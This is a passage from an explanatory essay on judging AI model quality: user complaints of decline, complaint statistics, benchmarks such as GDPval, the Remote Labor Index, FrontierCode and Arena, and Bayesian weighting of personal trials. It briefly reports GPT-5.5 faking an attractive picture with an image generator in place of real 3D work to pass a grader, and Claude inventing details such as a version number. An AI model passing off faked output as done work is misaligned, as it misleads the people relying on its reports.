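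A single vague report is weak evidence, because even a model with no fault sometimes gives bad answers. Suppose people are 1.1 times as likely to complain that a model "feels dumber" when it has a fault as when it doesn't. One complaint raises the odds of a fault by only 10%, but 50 independent complaints multiply them by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Complaints are seldom independent, though, because people read each other's posts and then reinterpret the bad answers they got themselves.

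It takes far fewer reports to detect a fault when users describe a specific symptom. Thai characters almost never appear in an English answer unless something is broken, so three reports of them are better evidence of a fault than a hundred reports of a general decline.

### Turning a complaint into evidence

Anthropic said that users made it possible to find the Claude Code faults by sending feedback through the tool or posting specific, reproducible examples. The most detailed complaint of that spring was Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from the logs of 6,852 of his coding sessions. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD took the complaint to GitHub, where Anthropic's developers handle bug reports.

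| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These counts are much better evidence than a memory that Claude used to be more careful, but some of the report's other numbers are less convincing. A script that stopped Claude from giving up early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. Vanik had built the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script didn't exist yet. He had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time to sometimes ten or more, across ten projects, so his work had changed along with the tool.

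The report linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that this affected only the display. He added that two other changes could have reduced how much Claude reasoned. From 9 February the model decided for itself how long to think, and in early March the default effort went down. The February change seems important given Vanik's weekly figures, although it is not among the three that Anthropic later blamed. Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit in the week of 16 February, about two weeks before the first of those three. A new model that arrived that month, or a change in Vanik's work, could also explain the early fall.

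Cherny later read five transcripts submitted by another user, who had set effort to high throughout, so the lower default was not to blame. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts can't show how common the problem was, and users disagreed about whether Cherny's suggested workaround helped. But the transcripts gave the engineers something more precise to investigate than a complaint that Claude had become stupid.

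Sometimes a developer can't reproduce a fault without the user's whole session. The programmer Armin Ronacher was investigating why Claude Opus 4.8 added nonsense to the end of otherwise correct file edits. He saw no failures with fresh prompts, but when he continued a session another user had sent him, the model failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. If the user had sent only the prompt that failed, Ronacher would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

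A user can also repeat a task to test a suspicion. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes a developer who checked 390,195 responses in his own logs and found that the model's reasoning stopped suspiciously often at exactly 516 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another user gave the model one hard problem ten times. Four attempts stopped at 516 tokens and were wrong, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 and were right. If the length of the reasoning had nothing to do with the result, the four wrong answers would be exactly the four short ones only once in 210 times, so ten runs were enough to make coincidence unlikely. OpenAI had not confirmed a cause at the time, and one problem can't show how many others were affected.

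### When no large fault turns up

In autumn 2025, users of Codex complained that it was getting worse. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week, moved its staff to the same set-up as its customers, and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the Codex team, OpenAI found no single large fault that would explain a consistent decline.

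The investigation found several small problems. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and some older hardware performed slightly worse. People had also changed how they used the tool. They were connecting more outside tools to it, and more of their sessions ran long enough for Codex to summarise the earlier conversation, with each summary making Codex less accurate. A user could have had worse results in October than in August with the same model.

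The investigation missed at least one real fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, traces a regression to a security measure that OpenAI shipped on 1 October, in version 0.43. OpenAI had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards without noticing it. The user reported the cause in January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed a day later. This fault may explain only a few of the complaints, but it shows that failing to find a problem is weaker evidence of its absence than it sounds. Similarly, a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability if the test might not have brought that ability out.

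### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the best-known argument about decline, many enthusiasts were convinced by July 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, while OpenAI denied having weakened it. That month, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and found large differences, which many readers took as proof of the decline. Willison (2023) remained sceptical and thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws now that the novelty had worn off.

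The study's most striking result came from asking whether numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really working out the answer. Because the original test contained only primes, the change in the default guess looked like a sharp drop in mathematical ability.

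Chen and colleagues later reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites still fell from 84% to 51%. The two findings may be compatible, because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed composites with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise. The March version may have handled easy numbers but not hard ones.

The coding result had a similar weakness. The June version added explanatory text around its code, and the test failed any answer that wouldn't run exactly as written, even if the code itself was correct. Other results were mixed. GPT-4 improved on knowledge questions that took several steps to answer, and its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5 did much better on the prime-number questions.

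Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. The change was certainly more than chance variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that performance might have got worse on some tasks while most metrics improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

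Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the distinction between capability and behaviour is little comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working. GPT-4 had got worse for a programmer whose software broke because of the extra text, but she would have been wrong to infer that it could no longer write the code.

### How many complaints are enough

Every popular model attracts complaints of decline, so a company has to know the usual number before it can learn anything from today's. Suppose it gets 100 a day on average when nothing is wrong, a serious fault would raise the average to 150, and there is such a fault on 5% of days. The odds of a fault today are then

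(5/95) × (chance of today's count with a fault) / (chance of today's count without one)

If the daily counts follow a bell curve, the answer depends heavily on how much they normally vary. The standard deviation is about 10, the square root of 100, if people complain independently, but it could easily be 20 if one popular post prompts many others.

| Complaints today | Chance of a fault (standard deviation 10) | Chance of a fault (standard deviation 20) |
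|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 130 | 39% | 9% |
| 140 | 99% | 26% |
| 150 | Over 99% | 55% |
| 160 | Over 99% | 81% |

With the larger spread, complaints have to rise by about half before a fault is more likely than not. The company should also count complaints per user. OpenAI noted in its Codex investigation that more people were using the tool, and more often, which would have produced more complaints even if the tool itself had not changed.

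Small faults can stay hidden in this variation for weeks. Suppose that 5% of answers disappoint people on a normal day, leading to 100 complaints, and that complaints rise in proportion to disappointing answers. A fault that spoils another 0.8% of answers would raise the daily count to 116, which nobody would notice, while one that spoils another 16% would raise it to 420. Anthropic's misrouting fault grew from 0.8% to 16%, which fits the company's account that reports at first looked like normal variation.

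A poll gives no baseline for comparison if nobody has asked the question before. Walker (2026) reports in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that, in a reader poll with more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were for the view that Gemini had got worse in recent months. Readers chose whether to vote, and the site had already covered complaints that Gemini was getting "dumber". The result may not be alarming, since readers might say much the same about any chatbot in any month.

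Some users have tried to replace complaints with a daily test. One tracker ran Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and reported a decline in January 2026. An Anthropic employee replied on Hacker News that the company had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it two days later. A co-author of the benchmark objected that running 50 tasks once a day was not enough and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error for 50 tasks is about seven percentage points, so chance alone could have produced a large drop, even in a week with a real fault. The tracker's maker agreed on Hacker News that the daily margins were too wide to be very useful and said that weekly totals were more sensitive.

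Researchers have also begun to collect complaints on a large scale. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, gathered Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025 and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used a language model to sort the problems into seven categories from a NIST risk framework, and it chose the right category for 87% of 200 entries the researchers had coded by hand. Complaints about whether the chatbot worked correctly were the most common. Privacy complaints were more prominent for Gemini and security complaints for Claude.

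These counts can't show which chatbot is the most reliable or private. Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, which favours complaints that other readers found interesting, and they didn't know how many people had used each product without trouble. The collection is more useful as a list of things to test. For instance, a company that had searched it for flattery could have written a test for sycophancy and measured how often it occurred on prompts that didn't come from complaints.

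## How evaluators build tests that represent many tasks

Complaints can give a company ideas for tests, but they can't show how often a chatbot fails, because few people post about requests that went fine. To measure that, evaluators have to choose tasks before they know how the chatbot will do on them. They also have to choose tasks whose results hold for many others they never tried.

### From a population to a list of tasks

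Evaluators first define the population, which is every task the result should describe. "Protein chemistry" is too vague. "Everything the chemists at this institute did at a computer last year" is better, because evaluators can tell whether a given task belongs.

Nobody has a complete list of those tasks, so evaluators need a sampling frame, which is a list or source that stands in for the population. Tasks missing from the frame can't get into the test, however many the evaluators draw.

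*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, introduced HELM, an early attempt at broad coverage. They laid out a grid of task types, kinds of text and languages, chose 16 core scenarios from it, and tested 30 models on accuracy and six other qualities, such as robustness and bias. Until then, the average model had results for only about 18% of those scenarios, so people often compared models using results from different tests. The paper also listed the parts of the grid that HELM didn't cover. But most of the scenarios came from existing academic datasets, so they reflected researchers' interests more closely than the tasks people do at work.

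Newer tests start from work that people pay for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a test from US economic statistics. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. GPT-4o classified every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

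To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork. They dropped categories they couldn't test fairly, such as local photography and search engine optimisation, where the client has to wait for the result. That left 43, and the finished test covers 23.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, draws from a much narrower range of tasks. Its tasks are changes to well-known open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers choose them.

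Next, evaluators divide the frame into strata, groups of similar tasks such as occupations, and draw some tasks from each. This guarantees that the test includes small domains. Differences between domains made a single domain a poor guide to the whole, but they add no sampling error when a test includes every domain in its population. The only sampling error left comes from variation between tasks within each domain.

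In theory, evaluators draw the tasks within a stratum at random, but in practice they use the tasks they can obtain. For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of those who applied. For the Remote Labor Index, 358 freelancers sold samples of past projects for an average of $41 each. Confidentiality alone would keep some kinds of work out of both tests. The usual margins of error are calculated as if tasks were drawn at random, so they don't include any bias from how the tasks were obtained. Mazeika and colleagues did check one feature of the Remote Labor Index sample, and found that its projects took people about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs.

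### Writing and checking the grading

Realistic tasks rarely have a single right answer. In GDPval, models produce work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal memos, so professionals from the same occupation compare it with a human expert's work and say which is better, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and two experts agree 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues tried to hide which work came from a model, but style could reveal it. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

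Expert time is expensive, so evaluators would like a model to do the grading. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which humans agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports less success with automated grading on the Remote Labor Index. The team tuned an automated judge until its pass rate matched that of human graders on four older models, then tried it on two new ones.

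| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models (used for tuning) | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it could roughly track progress, but its scores for the new models were two to three times too high. One reason is that a good judge needs the skills the test measures. When a client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and pictures made from it, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and faked an attractive picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this.

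Human graders on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time about whether work was acceptable. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time by rejecting nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work got more complex, and models now pass far more often, so the early figure is poor evidence of how consistent the grading is now.

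FrontierCode is an attempt to write down the experts' judgement in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) had maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed "blockers", faults that would stop them accepting a change, and lesser criteria such as readability. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and other solutions score according to the criteria they meet. Blockers can be exacting. Claude Opus 4.8 hit one on a task that required sending all of a program's warnings through a single new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but if anyone later changed where the function sends its text, the first line would be separated from the rest.

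The maintainers also tested their own grading criteria. Each wrote a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and tried to get it past the criteria, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether it would be rejected. OpenAI had found both kinds of fault when it audited the SWE-bench tests. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but Cognition was evaluating its own product.

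### Secret tasks, fixed set-ups and repeated runs

Evaluators keep most tasks secret to limit contamination. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, of which ten are public. OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. Cognition chose not to release any when it launched FrontierCode. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find broken tasks. Epoch AI, which reviews other people's benchmarks, gave FrontierCode 1.1 the verdict "Not enough info", which leaves open whether the test is sound or flawed.

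Evaluators also need to hold the set-up constant, including the budget for long tasks. In its update of the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when the task needed one. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client and returned the work for revision until it accepted the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the index's launch in October 2025. Both the models and the harness had improved a lot, and nobody has measured how much of the gain came from each.

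Evaluators also have to decide in advance how to score refusals. Fable 5 declined some questions because of its safeguards, and Anthropic offered an option in which Opus 4.8 answered them instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of independent tests when those substitute answers counted, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures. Both rules are defensible, because the combined score is relevant to a user who will get Opus 4.8's answers when her questions trigger the safeguards, while a researcher comparing the two models would want to score them separately.

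Evaluators also repeat runs. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort, averaged the results, and reported the level with the best average. Picking the best level favours models with more levels, though only slightly if the averages are stable. For GDPval's headline results, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt. These nine comparisons per task reduce the effect of lucky runs and unusual graders, but they don't increase the number of tasks.

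### Weighting the strata

A test with several strata produces several scores, and evaluators have to decide how to combine them. Suppose a model scores 90 on drafting and summarising text, 60 on analysing data and 30 on planning experiments. In a university's administrative office, 70% of the work might be drafting and summarising, 20% data analysis and 10% planning. In the chemist's laboratory, the shares might be 20%, 30% and 50%.

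| | Drafting | Data | Planning | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 90 | 60 | 30 | |
| Office weights | 70% | 20% | 10% | 78 |
| Laboratory weights | 20% | 30% | 50% | 51 |

For the office, the sum is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 30, or 78. For the laboratory, it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 30, or 51. Both scores are correct, and testing the model on more tasks wouldn't bring them closer. The office manager and the chemist may disagree about whether the model is any good even if they agree about every answer it gave.

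The weights can also change which model is better. A second model that scores 75, 65 and 50 would get 70.5 in the office, which is lower than the first model, but 59.5 in the laboratory, which is higher.

Real tests have strata as uneven as these. Lu and colleagues report Claude Opus 4.8's score on the hardest 50 tasks of the first FrontierCode (13.4%), the hardest 100 (34.3%) and all 150 (51.8%). It therefore scored roughly 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. Its overall score would be about 73% with the office's weights on the easy, middle and hard tasks, and about 41% with the laboratory's. A reader who sees only "13.4%" in a headline could easily mistake it for the model's success rate at programming.

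An obvious source of weights for a test of everyday use is the logs that AI companies keep of what people ask. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a large sample of messages. By the middle of 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical advice, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while only 4.2% of messages were about programming.

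Test content is very different from everyday use. Some of the best-known benchmarks test programming, and a GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average. Someone who wants a recipe or a less stiff paragraph will learn little from either. Usage also differs between products. Anthropic's Economic Index found in September 2025 that computing and mathematical tasks made up about 36% of conversations on Claude's website, so task weights based on one company's users can be badly wrong for another's.

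Work by Vafa and colleagues on human generalisation implies that people mostly ask a model for things they expect it to do. Logs will therefore contain few examples of work that models do badly or that nobody has thought of giving them, and a test weighted by logs will overstate how capable the model is. Partly for this reason, Patwardhan and colleagues started from occupations, so that they could cover areas where few people had adopted AI yet. Logs are suited to measuring how well a model serves its present users, and occupations to finding out which work it could take on next, but a test that is representative for one purpose can be quite misleading for the other.

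### Reporting results by domain

If evaluators publish the score for each stratum, readers can apply their own weights, but each stratum then needs enough tasks to give a reliable score. With a limit of 300 tasks, the evaluators in the example could divide them in proportion to the office's weights or give each stratum 100.

| | 210, 60 and 30 tasks | 100 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error, office score | ±4.1 points | ±4.6 points |
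| Margin of error, planning score | ±16 points | ±9 points |

These are 95% margins. The variance of the weighted score is the sum of the strata's variances, each multiplied by the square of that stratum's weight. Equal numbers per stratum make the office's score slightly less precise but nearly halve the uncertainty about planning, the stratum the chemist would want to look up. A test for a single customer should follow that customer's weights, while a test for the public works better with roughly equal numbers.

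GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, but OpenAI reported its results on a public set that includes only five of them. If each task were scored as a win or a loss, a 50% success rate on five tasks would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. The overall result is fairly solid, but the results for single occupations are little more reliable than those from the chemist's ten questions.

### Three frames and their results

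| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large US sectors | Past freelance projects, mostly from Upwork | Changes to open-source software, chosen by maintainers |
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects | Tasks from about 56 software projects |
| Grading | Professionals compare the model's work with an expert's | Three people judge whether a client would accept the work | Tests and written criteria, some of them marked by a language model |
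| Recent result | Claude Opus 4.1 equalled or beat the expert 47.6% of the time (October 2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% (November 2026) |
| Main blind spot | Physical work, unwritten knowledge, dealing with people | Work with clients or in teams, back-end programming | Private company code, and all work other than programming |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the two results for Fable 5.2. The 2.5% at the launch of the Remote Labor Index was about six projects out of 240, and 41.3% is about 99. If the projects were a random sample, the newer figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

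GDPval has no equally recent score against human experts. OpenAI reported none for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, runs a version called GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks competitors by who beats whom. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had a rating of 1,853, 130 points ahead of Fable 5. On the usual scale, that lead means Fable 5.1 would win about 68% of their comparisons. But the ratings don't show whether either model's work is as good as a professional's.

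In October 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against professionals on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests used real work and compared the model's product with a professional's, but their tasks differed. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include work such as architecture and game development, in which models of the time often couldn't check their results or fix their mistakes. The freelance projects also took longer, averaging 29 hours. Anyone who quoted just one of these results that autumn as "AI's performance on real work" was generalising from one set of tasks.

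What makes a task hard for models can differ between tests. On GDPval, models won less often the longer the task took a professional, but on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with task length. There, models failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. A rule that predicts failures in office work may therefore not predict them in design work.

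Each test also leaves out some of the difficulty of the work it represents. GDPval's prompts, for example, describe the job fully. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their length, removing hints about where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Users in the medical study by Bean, Payne and colleagues similarly left out information.

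Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) deliberately restores this difficulty. Its prompts are informal, and its criteria include requirements that a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the bug report didn't mention. The new version also has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, while Kimi K3, an open model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models. So the choice of tasks can change a ranking even when the frame stays almost the same.

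Some evaluators don't try to cover the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general test from shares of GDP or lists of occupations. They expect AI companies to earn their first trillion dollars in a few fields where very capable models repay their cost. Their test therefore covers 11 such fields, including chip design, biology and trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) reports that the test has 206 tasks and that the best model scored 12% at launch. This selection is reasonable for an investor tracking the frontier, but a labour ministry would need a test that also covers workers such as clerks and estate agents, even if the most expensive model isn't worth using for their work.

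The frame can also be a single workplace. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, took tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged models by the standard they would apply to a colleague. The test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for employees in a second round, which included those two newer models. The frame is close to ideal for Epoch AI's purpose, which was to learn about its own jobs, but 11 tasks from one research institute would be weak evidence about office work in general.

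### Predicting success from what a task requires

With all of these tests, evaluators measure success on one set of tasks and assume it carries over to similar ones. They can instead rate how much each task demands of various abilities and use the ratings to predict success on new tasks. The best-known example is ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

ADeLe contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Each question has a rating on each of 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge. Ratings run from 0, which means the question requires almost none of that ability, to "5+". Written descriptions define the levels, so a 3 should mean the same in a law question as in a physics question.

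Evaluators profile a model by plotting its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. The rate normally falls as demand rises, and the level at which it reaches 50% measures the model's ability on that scale. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from past results how the ratings relate to success and predicts whether the model will answer a new question correctly. It also uses a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, since random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the assessor's predictions worked well even for tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

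The ratings are also a direct check on construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. If a supposed test of reasoning demands little reasoning and a lot of specialist knowledge, the ratings will show it. Because the levels are absolute, they keep their meaning when models improve.

The chemist could work around the lack of a membrane protein benchmark by having her questions rated and looking up how the model does on others with the same profile. But the prediction would be only as good as the scales. Knowledge of membrane proteins and knowledge of volcanoes could get the same high rating for natural science, and a model might know much more about one than the other. Kelly and colleagues also found that a model's failure on one prompt barely predicted failure on near-copies of it. Near-copies would get nearly identical ratings, so an assessor that uses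 only the ratings could not predict which of them the model will fail. It can predict a success rate for a type of question much better than the result on a single question.

### Pooling thousands of personal trials

Another way to cover many tasks is to let users supply them. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, so that a model with rating *R*₁ should beat one with rating *R*₂ with probability

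1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each vote is a small personal trial, but nearly everyone brings a different prompt, so the pooled votes avoid the main weakness of a single trial. Hiding the models' names also stops voters from rewarding a brand.

To test how well users judge, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had experts check some of the votes. Users agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, only a little less often than two experts agreed with each other. But the better answer should have been easier to spot in this check, because the paired models were much further apart in ability than today's leading models are.

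When two answers are about equally good, style can decide the vote. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on Arena, added the length of each answer and its use of headings, bold text and lists to the statistical model to estimate how much these features contributed to winning. Length mattered most by far. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default. The adjustment is a good but incomplete answer to the criticism. It can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also penalise models whose answers are longer because they are more complete. It also doesn't remove the effect of subtler qualities that please voters, such as flattery.

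A more serious dispute concerns which models companies submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, and chance moved each one's rating by a standard deviation of ten points, the highest would come out about 20 points above its true rating. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error. But if voters really do prefer one version, a company that publishes it keeps the higher rating, perhaps without having improved anything else.

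Meta submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, which came second on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025. The version people could download came 32nd when Arena tested it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the large companies got more data from Arena. Arena showed their models to voters more often and removed them less often than open models, so the companies saw more of the prompts that voters write. In an experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's result on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts with a language model as the judge, by up to 112% in relative terms. The experiment did not measure how much the model's rating from human votes would rise.

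Arena's operators said that the analysis contained errors. They told the news site TechCrunch that any company could submit models, and that the process wasn't unfair just because one company chose to submit more tests than another. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models, since the public couldn't try them. The point about access is fair, but it doesn't remove the bias, because a company with the staff to prepare 27 versions has more chances at a high score than one that can prepare only a single version. After the Llama 4 episode, Arena changed its rules to require clearer labelling of customised models.

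*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from the criticisms that such leaderboards measure how well answers persuade typical users. That seems too strong, given how often voters agreed with experts, but the point about typical users is right. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Neither the voters nor their prompts are drawn from a sampling frame, and a pool of volunteers doesn't become more representative as it grows. If one prompt in 10,000 is about membrane proteins, losing every vote on those prompts would lower a model's overall share of wins by at most 0.01 percentage points.

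## How to combine a personal trial with published results

Suppose the chemist's model scores 70% on a broad published test but answers only two of her ten questions correctly. The published score is a reasonable first guess at the model's success rate in her field, which the test didn't measure separately, and her own results are a reason to revise that guess. How far she should revise it depends mostly on how much the model's success rate varies between fields.

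### How far ten results should move an estimate

She can describe her first guess with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape and work like counts of earlier successes and failures. If the curve has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

*a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1

and *a* is *m* times that total. After *r* right answers to *n* questions, her estimate becomes

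(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

In her case *m* is 0.7 and *s* is the standard deviation between domains. If *s* is 0.15, then *a* + *b* is about 8.3 and *a* is about 5.8, so the published score carries the weight of about eight of her own questions. Her estimate falls to (5.8 + 2)/(8.3 + 10), or about 43%, with a 95% range from 22% to 65%. If *s* is only 0.05, the published score carries the weight of 83 questions, and her ten results lower the estimate only to about 65%.

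| Spread between domains | Published score is worth | Her estimate after 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 83 questions | 65% |
| 6 points | 57 questions | 63% |
| 14 points | 10 questions | 45% |
| 15 points | 8 questions | 43% |
| 25 points | 2 questions | 30% |

Two of these spreads come from real data. Opus 4.8's spread on *SkillForgeBench* was about 14 points, and the success rates of the 22 job families that Mertens and colleagues compared have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The second figure is an average over many models, so it is probably too small for any one of them. About 15 points seems a better guess for the chemist.

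Her result is surprising even then. A model with an average of 70% would get two or fewer right in a randomly chosen field about 2% of the time if the spread is 15 points, and about 0.3% of the time if it is 5 points. Before she concludes that membrane proteins are a weak spot, she should consider ordinary explanations that the formula doesn't account for, such as picking unusually hard questions, marking some answers wrongly or leaving the reasoning effort on low.

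### What the results mean for other fields

The same ten answers should hardly change what she expects from the model on contract law. They could mean that the model is weak in her field or that it is weaker everywhere than its score suggests, but a large published test has already measured its average performance well. If she added her ten answers to a test of 2,000 questions, a score of 70% would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point.

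Nearly all of the revision therefore applies to her own field. Some of it should also apply to neighbouring fields, depending on ρ, the correlation between the two fields' departures from the model's average. If both fields vary equally, the estimate for the second field changes by roughly ρ times the change in the first. Her estimate for her own field fell by 27 points, so with an invented ρ of 0.5 for enzyme chemistry, her estimate there would fall by about 14 points, to 56%. With a ρ of 0.05 for contract law, her estimate would fall by about one point.

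*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler version of this idea. It treats domains as independent but the subdomains within each as related, so results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain. Researchers with enough data can estimate the relations between fields instead of assuming them. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects, and make the scores for each domain more accurate by drawing on results from the others. The chemist has data on only one model in one field, so she has to guess ρ.

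### When the published test has nothing similar

If the only published scores are for competition mathematics and programming, 70% is a poor first guess for protein chemistry. She should also use a much wider curve, because the standard deviation between the tested domains only measures how much scores vary among domains of that kind.

The widest sensible choice treats every success rate as equally likely, which means setting *a* and *b* to 1. Her estimate is then (1 + 2)/(2 + 10), or 25%, with a range from 6% to 52%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend this starting point for small tests. They warn that a more specific starting point can be arbitrary and bias the result. This is a fair objection to the calculation above, where the answer moved from 43% to 65% depending on the assumed spread. But ignoring a relevant published score loses information.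 If her conclusion depends on which reasonable spread she assumes, she should report the range of answers and test more questions.

Published scores can help a user decide which models to try, because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others.

### A trial that deserves more weight

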